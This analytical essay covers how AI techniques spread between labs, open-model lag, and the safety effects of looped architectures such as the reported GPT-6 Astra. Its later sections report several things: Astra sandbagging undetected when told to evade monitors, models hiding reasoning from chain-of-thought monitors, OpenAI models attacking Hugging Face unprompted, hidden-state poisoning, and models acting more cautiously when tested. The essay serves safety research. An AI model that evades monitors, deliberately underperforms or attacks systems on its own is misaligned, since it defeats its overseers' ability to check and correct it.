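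Howard's rule would not stop progress for long. Once a rival used the best model to build a better one, the promise would have to pass to the new leader. Howard opposes slowing down and meant to show an inconsistency. He is persuasive about the inconsistency, because Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively in their own work before its release, although the company said at the time that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

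Anthropic apologized within two days and made the limits visible. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that it had chosen a hidden one to release the model quickly (Willison, 2026). Under the revised rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the chat applications pass a flagged request to a weaker model and tell the user, while the API refuses it by default and gives a reason. The limits cover pretraining software, training one model across many machines, and AI chip design.

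The company gave two reasons for the limits. In the system card, it worries about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that the limits protect the American lead in chips and in the software that runs them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to use the model to speed up their own work.

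The limits mostly apply to making an idea run at large scale. Someone with a new attention formula can probably still get help testing it in a small network.

### What spreads quickly and what spreads slowly

Whether a technique is published is a weaker predictor of how fast it spreads than one might expect. Google's mixture of experts was public from the start but took almost seven years to spread, while OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and o1 had competitors within months. Rotary positions, the position signal from a small company in Shenzhen, are a fifth case.

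| Technique | Could outsiders see that it worked? | What a useful test required | Time until others had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions | Yes, in any small model | A few lines of code | Under 3 months, in EleutherAI's GPT-J |
| Reasoning models | Yes, in the product | A small model and problems with checkable answers | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes, in a blind contest | A small network and public data | 7 months |
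| GPT-3 | Yes, in the paper and the product | Millions of dollars of compute | 7 months for DeepMind, 23 for Meta |
| Mixture of experts | Mainly in Google's own results | Large models and special software | Almost 7 years |

The techniques that spread fastest were simple enough to explain in a few sentences, produced an obvious improvement, and were cheap for a small team to test. When a useful test was expensive, organizations with money and experience caught up first. Mixture of experts spread slowly because a small trial showed little of its benefit and a large one required new software.

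Anything that goes into a new large model also has a minimum lag. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of its release would need about three months for the training run. Methods that work on a finished model, such as distillation, don't have to wait for such a run.

These cases probably make spread look faster than it is, because a technique that never left its lab would have no date to put in the table. Recipes made of many small improvements are the most likely to stay in the lab. No single part is visible in the product, copying one part gains an outsider only a few percent, and the people who know how the parts fit together may all work in the same building.

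## How much of a lab's lead rests on techniques that others lack?

A lab that keeps many small improvements to itself may be ahead because of them, or because it has more compute or better data. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate these causes in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), using 809 models that appeared between October 2022 and March 2025.

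### Splitting a score into its causes

Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, with scores corrected for lucky guesses. They calculated each model's training compute with the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, and fitted this equation to the data:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + 0.79·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model gets right and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The data covers three periods, and δ is the same for every model from the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν is the same for every model from one developer, and ε is what remains for each model.

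Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1, so the extra compute raises its odds to 2.2 and its score to 2.2/3.2 ≈ 69%. A model that already gets 90% right has odds of 9, which rise to 19.8, a score of about 95%.

The other terms convert into compute in the same way, with a term of size a equivalent to a factor of 10^(a/0.79). δ is 0.69 higher for models of the last period than for those of the first, so a developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 score with 7.5 times less compute. Byrnes's estimate of under tenfold since 2018 implies much slower progress, partly because he leaves out gains from better data, which δ includes.

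### Compute at the frontier, technique below it

Compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models, and developer effects explain 14–18%. The developer share rises to as much as 34% in narrower samples, such as the large models of the major developers. Shared progress explains only a few percent. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. A lab's own models should differ less than that if its lead came from secret techniques that it used in all of them.

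The results change when Mertens and colleagues follow only the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, with 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, with 84.6%. They also compared Google's Flan-UL2, an early model that passed 15%, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest later model from a major developer to do so. The table breaks down both changes in log-odds.

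| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this estimate, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and the added compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. But Minitron 4B matched Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to making up the difference.

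In the equation, a better technique multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small model as in a large one. Its effect looks minor at the frontier only because labs increased compute by a factor of thousands over the same two years. Developers of small models deliberately limit compute, so nearly all their gains have to come from something else. They can also train a small model many times and keep the best recipe, while a lab can attempt its largest run only a few times. The study suggests this explanation too, but it found no statistically significant link between the size of a developer's models and their efficiency.

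### Problems with the estimate

The largest developer effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which were each about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers. Both have published much of how they did it, so "secret" is a poor word for the developer effects. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-like material that stronger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and training what was left to imitate the original.

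The equation counts only that last step, about 2 × 10²¹ operations. By the same formula, the original model took about 7 × 10²³, some 300 times as many and more than Flan-UL2 needed. The fiftyfold saving is real for a company that already has the larger model, but it is a poor guide to the computation needed to train from scratch. Mertens and colleagues state that the developer effect includes datasets and teacher models, so it doesn't isolate technique.

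The data provide little evidence about whether secrets matter for the labs that keep them. The estimates put OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of small developers and Anthropic at about 9 times. But the standard error for OpenAI is so large that a rough 95% interval runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to about 550 times it.

Closed labs don't disclose training compute, so the study takes its figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. If the site's figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, the contribution of compute in the table falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model's own contribution rises from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be by far the largest contribution.

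Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without those 16 models, and compute again came out ahead. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%. However, the table for this check contains an error. Its parts add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5, and the two listed scores imply a rise of 1.8.

Another oddity is that shared progress appears to stop between early 2024 and early 2025, with the term δ at 0.70 for the second period and 0.69 for the third. The makeup of the sample is a more likely cause than a real halt in progress. Of the 809 models, 770 come from a public leaderboard and derive from only 211 base models. The leaderboard dates each model by its upload, so a 2024 adaptation of a 2023 model counts as a 2024 model even though its pretraining used older methods.

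The study leaves out reasoning models because its measure of compute doesn't cover the computation they do while answering. This excludes the best recent case of one lab having a technique its rivals lacked. When the ten reasoning models, including o1, were added back, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but still contributed most. A second benchmark, of hard mathematics problems, gave broadly similar results, with shared progress equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5.

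The study's 80–90% figure for the role of compute at the frontier also compares the best model of 2023 with the best of 2025, so it doesn't measure a lab's lead, which is a gap between two labs at one moment. If one lab has ten times the compute of another and methods three times as efficient, compute accounts for about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale and methods for one third. If the two labs had equal compute, methods and data would account for all of the gap, however much compute both had added since 2023.

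### Can copying make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI asked whether labs with less compute could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A new technique narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than the lab with more. If a method halves everyone's compute needs, the gap is still tenfold.

Frontier labs copy techniques too, which limits how much copying by others narrows their lead. They read DeepSeek's papers and can inspect any open model. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so even with copying they still need to do their own research.

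Distillation helps followers more than the leader, because the leading lab has no stronger model to learn from. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its recipe included other improvements besides distillation. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet come close to them in everyday use. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on questions that need a lot of stored knowledge.

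Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation narrows the tenfold compute gap several-fold and that the poorer labs probably can't close the rest. By the MIT equation, if the poorer lab's model scores 50%, a richer lab with ten times the compute would score 69%. If distillation is worth a factor of four in compute, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold, and the richer lab would score 58% to the poorer lab's 50%. The poorer lab benefits from distillation only as long as the richer lab sells access to its best model.

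### How many months behind?

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones shows how long a lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already reached. By that count, on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Most of the best open-weight models now come from China.

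By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as level if it beats the closed model in just 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

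Open models lag further behind on tests that their developers haven't seen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only two months behind. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests.

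Even a single model can have several lags. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and these are the estimates for it:

- 3.4 months on a public index of benchmarks, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.
- About six months overall and four in cybersecurity, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).
- Four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

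Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month later, did better than GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity but still fell well short of the frontier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In 41 tasks that called for a working exploit, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness with the accusations of distillation. The connection is plausible, since closed labs try to block requests for exploits and a rival would have few such answers to learn from, but the weakness does not prove distillation.

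Sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from an earlier six to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla promotes open software and such rates rarely stay constant. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag to grow, with Chinese models as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and measures against distillation.

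All these figures compare released models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable ones, so the true gap to the frontier is probably larger.

### Why a short lag has more than one explanation

A lag of a few months could mean that secrets are valuable but spread quickly, or that they were never worth much. Suppose a frontier lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. That is roughly what one gets by combining the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute with Epoch's estimate that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. A rival four months behind then has 12^(4/12) = 2.3 times less effective compute. Very different situations produce that same gap:

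- The labs have equal compute, and the leader's private techniques are worth 2.3×. The rival needs four months to copy them, by which time the leader has found new ones.
- Both labs know the same techniques, and the rival has 2.3 times less compute.
- Both labs know the same techniques, the rival has ten times less compute, and distillation makes up a factor of 4.3.

Knowing the gap in compute rules out some of these. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index, 148 to 150. If the compute gap is tenfold and distillation is worth a factor of four, then

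gap in effective compute = 10 × (leader's advantage in technique) / 4

and each lag implies a value for the leader's techniques.

| Lag | Gap in effective compute | Leader's advantage in technique |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9× | 0.7× |
| 4 months | 2.3× | 0.9× |
| 6 months | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| 8 months | 5.2× | 2.1× |

A value below 1 means that the rival has the better techniques. The public indexes therefore suggest that the leaders' secret techniques give them no net advantage, while CAISI's private tests suggest that these techniques double their effective compute. If distillation is worth a factor of eight, every value in the last column doubles.

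A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If it is right, distillation explains more of why Chinese labs lag so little, and the American labs' own techniques are worth more than the lag suggests. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, though, and DeepSeek's published inventions show that Chinese labs have good techniques of their own.

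Comparing two rich labs avoids much of the uncertainty about distillation. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, nearly eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147, three points lower than GPT-5. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. Even so, xAI had far more compute than Moonshot and apparently more than OpenAI spent on GPT-5, but didn't take the lead. OpenAI's advantage must have come from better techniques, better data or better use of both, and we can't separate these using the public figures.

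## What would follow if one lab found a better architecture now?

Google published the transformer in June 2017, before building a product on it, and OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later. A lab that found something comparable now would have customers to win, rivals able to train a competing model within months, and much stricter rules on publication, so it would probably disclose as little as it could.

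The closest recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that the model's new architecture could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The reported design is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times on each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that statement. A looped transformer can still look up individual earlier tokens, so it improves the transformer rather than replacing it, but the episode still shows how a lab, its rivals and safety researchers behave when an architecture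 changes.

### Published, copied or kept secret

| | Published at once | Copied within months | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals learn | The design and its main settings | That it works, and roughly how | That the product got better |
| What they must do | Trial runs, then a full training run | The same, after working out the details | The same, after finding the idea themselves |
| Plausible delay | 4 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | Until a leak or an independent discovery |

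The delays are rough guesses. Even if the design were fully published, rivals would need the three months or so that a large training run takes, because converting an already trained model often works poorly. For example, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, passes each token through its 22 blocks twice. According to Raschka, its developers got better results by training it that way from the start than by converting an ordinary transformer.

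Software for serving the model can take longer. ByteDance's looped model Ouro can let easy tokens leave the loop early, but vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, doesn't support this. Every token therefore went through every pass in the tests of Ouro reported in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026). Unsuitable chips would hold rivals back longest, but they would usually hold back the lab that found the design too, since most labs buy from the same supplier. Looping needs no new chips. A design that carries a state from each token to the next is harder to run efficiently, and the hardware efficiency of the Recurrent Looped Transformer had not been established when Yifan Zhang announced it on September 12.

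Rivals who read about Astra's design had little need to copy it, because several groups were evidently working on the idea already. Looped transformers date from 2018, and Microsoft Research published *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen, 2026) only 15 days after Astra came out, too soon for the paper to be a reaction to the leak.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the gain. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That looks too high for a large model, because running 22 blocks twice takes about as much arithmetic, and as large a key-value cache, as running 44 different blocks once. Looping saves the memory for the weights. In SMELT, a more careful comparison that Raschka summarizes, the looped and ordinary models had about the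 same arithmetic per token, number of weights and cache size, and looping cut the training compute for a given loss by 6.8% to 18%. If a frontier lab's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that saving equals ten days to a month of ordinary progress. A threefold gain would equal about five months, and a tenfold gain about eleven.

The lead from a small gain would therefore disappear before a rival could finish its training run. A tenfold gain would give a lab a lead longer than three consecutive runs, though a rival that knew the design would need only one run to adopt it. Only a design with a steeper scaling curve could keep the lab that found it ahead for years.

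### What rivals could notice from outside

A lower price is the weakest clue that a lab has found a better architecture. The lab could leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit, and a price cut could equally come from new chips or an attempt to gain market share. Speed is a slightly better clue. Epoch AI used it to guess that OpenAI's small models have several times fewer weights than its large ones, but a fast answer can also mean that the company has put fewer users on each processor.

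Long inputs allow a sharper test of whether a model uses full attention or a recurrent design. If a prompt grows from 100,000 to 400,000 tokens, full attention makes 16 times as many comparisons, while a recurrent layer does 4 times as much work. An outsider can time the model on both prompts and see which growth is closer. Feed-forward layers blur the result because their work grows in proportion to the text, and caches reused between requests blur it too. Asking for random strings hidden in the text would help separate the designs, because a model that relied wholly on a fixed-size state should start to lose them as their number grows, though a hybrid with a few attention layers could pass.

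The strongest clue in Astra's case was its behavior. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes how outside researchers had the model answer immediately, without a written chain of thought, and compared its success with how long people take on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 had succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 3 minutes. The researchers estimate that Astra does so on tasks that take 15 to 40 minutes. The largest gains came on tasks with many dependent steps, such as following a chain of references through a list, where accuracy rose from 63% to 100%.

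The estimate is shaky. Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail them all. On the set of short-answer tasks, this lowered the figure from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics. The jump is probably real, and it is what one would expect from a network that can do more steps in one pass. But better pretraining, which is Pachocki's explanation, would also produce it. Rivals can learn from such a test that something has changed, but not whether to look for a new architecture.

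### Could a secret design give a lasting lead?

Frontier companies can use more of the best AI for their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. Epoch AI calls this possibility a wildcard. Whether the lead widens depends on r, the returns to research. In one example, a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind, and the leader's first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the leader's output is 1.4 times the rival's after six months and 3.3 times after 34 months. If r is 0.5, the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to about 1.15. A secret architecture would therefore give its owner a decisive advantage if r is 2, but only a temporary one if r is 0.5.

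The decisive version may not hold even if r is high, because rivals' AI systems would be searching too. Pachocki, who believes in recursive self-improvement, writes that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute" (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). If so, companies with similar amounts of compute will tend to find similar things at similar times. Secrets also get out, as Astra's reported design did before the model was on sale. The lab that found the architecture could reduce that risk by keeping the model for internal use, but it would then give up the revenue that pays for its compute.

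A better architecture would probably stay secret longest if nobody outside the lab had a reason to look for it. This could happen if the design did worse than transformers in every small experiment and better only in runs that a handful of companies can afford. Looping already helps open models with a few billion weights, so outsiders have a reason to study it.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

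A better architecture might be one that learns while it works. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the usual safety tests, done before release, would not stay valid for such a model, because its users would no longer have the weights that the testers examined.

The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns for six months from users, none of whom needs to be an attacker. It learns about exploits from security researchers who discuss them legitimately. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have good reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less. It may even learn to recognize formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them.

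Repeating the tests would be expensive. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 5%. A lab that releases a model every three months runs these tests once per release. If the weights changed daily, it would need 90 times as many tests, and if 1,000 business customers also each had their own copy, it would need 90,000 times as many. The tests could also leak into the data the model learns from, which would teach it to pass them.

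The Initiative lists four responses and concedes that none is fully developed:

- A limit on drift would force new tests once a model has moved too far from the version that passed. The difficulty is measuring the distance. When a language model edited its own weights, subtracting one direction from one layer's output changed its accuracy by four points, whereas the researchers' much larger random noise in a few rows hardly mattered.
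- Logs of what the model learned would help investigators after an accident. These are cheap. A small add-on of 19 MB, saved every day for a year, takes up 7 GB per customer.
- Separating fixed parts, which hold the safety training, from parts that learn sounds like a firewall but isn't one. In the two-weight network that forgot task A, one weight never changed, and the answer was still wrong because the other did.
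- Continuous certification would give regulators a live view of the model's behavior, which would be a much closer relationship than either side has now.

OpenAI already bears some of that last cost. Astra's weights are frozen, but OpenAI still monitors all of the model's tool use for misbehavior, "with significant compute cost", according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

The essay's most hopeful suggestion is to check a model's internal mechanism instead of its behavior. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce a model's refusals, software could check those 50 after every update. That would take far less work than running thousands of prompts and might catch damage before it showed in the answers. But present methods describe a network at one moment, and methods for following features as the weights change aren't mature.

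### What is lost when reasoning leaves the text

Looping worries safety researchers for a different reason. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, so a person or a second model can read it and look for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, calls this a new and fragile opportunity. Reading the reasoning has already been useful. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

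An ordinary transformer can't carry a train of thought through more steps than it has layers unless it writes something down, so its architecture partly guarantees that hard reasoning shows up in the text. Running all 48 of Marin's layers twice would raise the limit to 96. Feeding the last layer's output into the next token's computation removes the limit. A four-layer model that did this over 1,000 tokens could pass a hidden train of thought through 4,000 layers in a row. Recurrence from one token to the next is therefore a greater threat to monitoring than repeating layers. Judging by Pachocki's account of Astra's depth, Astra doesn't use it on any large scale.

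The limit on looping may rise, though. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a 7-million-weight model that keeps improving on hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 steps. But that model is tiny and specialized, and Nanbeige's developers found little gain beyond two passes in a language model. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow with deeper loops. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

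Readable reasoning is also becoming less useful for monitoring, though no change in architecture has been confirmed as a cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges what Astra did. This monitor detects less than it did with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes less and often leaves out the part that would reveal what it did. Astra can also control the form of its reasoning on request. When told to alternate capital and small letters throughout, it did so while solving a physics problem correctly. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 had done so in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When told to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

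These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when asked to hide its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and Astra crossed security limits less often than its predecessor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning. But it links that rise to Astra's greater ability to work without writing. Extra depth would plausibly add to this ability, so an indirect contribution from architecture is hard to rule out. Pachocki gives three causes: models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without it.

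Experiments on open models suggest that looping does some harm, but less than the first reactions implied. Wang and colleagues included the right answer in a question as the user's guess, told the model not to mention it, and checked whether the model acknowledged relying on it in its written reasoning. They ran the same 1.4-billion-weight Ouro model with four passes and with eight.

| Subject | Score with 4 passes | Score with 8 passes |
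|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

A higher score means the monitor caught more of the hidden influence. On the other five tasks, the number of passes made little clear difference, and looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. This fits Raschka's view that a more capable model needs to write less, whatever its design.

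Reasoning in hidden vectors can sometimes be monitored too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) translated such reasoning into words and trained monitors on the result. The monitors did as well as a direct probe of the network's internal state on mathematics but worse on question answering, where performance also dropped on unfamiliar material. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish measurements of whether monitoring still works, beginning with whether the model still needs written reasoning for hard problems. That would be a modest demand, because it lets developers choose the method and reveals little about the architecture.

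### Do the tools for looking inside carry over?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers, which matters more if the model's text reveals less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods mainly on transformers. Basic questions about recurrent models remain open, including how a model's state stores and updates information and how to trace a cause through a series of updates.

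Attention is convenient to study because its shares record where each word's information came from. In the example "the dog barked", "barked" took 66.5% of its information from "dog". A recurrent state merges its inputs, but in the simplest kind, linear attention, each word's contribution can still be recovered. Linear attention adds up values in proportion to their scores, which were 0, 4 and 2 in the example, so "dog" contributed two thirds. To calculate this, a monitor must keep the keys that the model discards, which uses some of the memory that the design was meant to save. The method fails for memories that learn through gradient steps on a small network, as in Titans, because their contents can't be split into separate contributions.

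General tools carry over better. Researchers have used them to read next-token guesses from Mamba's middle layers and to steer the model by adding a vector to its internal state. But such work has so far led to few practical improvements in state-space models, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). Software for studying Mamba also exists, but most research still concerned transformers almost three years after Mamba became public, according to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026). This gives some idea of how far safety research would lag behind a new architecture, even a published one.

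Hybrids have their own weaknesses. *CLASP* (2026) deals with attacks that poison the hidden state of models such as Jamba but don't affect pure transformers. The formula for Mamba-2 shows why the state is vulnerable. A token with a large step size keeps only 14% of the old state, so five in a row would leave less than 0.01%. Tokens can't erase a key-value cache this way, so an instruction at the start of the text stays in the cache until the software removes it.

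### Designs that may be easier to inspect

Some new designs might be easier to interpret than transformers. Dragon Hatchling keeps about 95% of its internal values at zero, and its developers argue that this makes it easier to link each nonzero value to a concept. They also report individual connections that strengthen when the text turns to a particular subject. The evidence comes from small models, and training a transformer to keep most of its internal values at zero might give a similar benefit.

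Looped models could help too. Ouro can stop after any pass, so its state after each pass has to give a sensible next-token prediction, and a monitor could record how that prediction changes between passes. This would show where the extra computation changed the answer, though seldom why, and a series of single-token predictions is much less informative than a written argument.

Slow change in architecture helps safety research. Because companies have shared a basic design for nine years, a method developed on one transformer has a fair chance of working on another company's model and on next year's. Recent hybrids disrupt this less than a replacement would, since many of their layers are familiar. A secret replacement would be worse for safety research than a published one, because outside researchers wouldn't know which of their tools still applied and would have no open copy to practice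 on. Wang and colleagues had to study looping in models with a few billion weights because those were the only suitable ones they could get.
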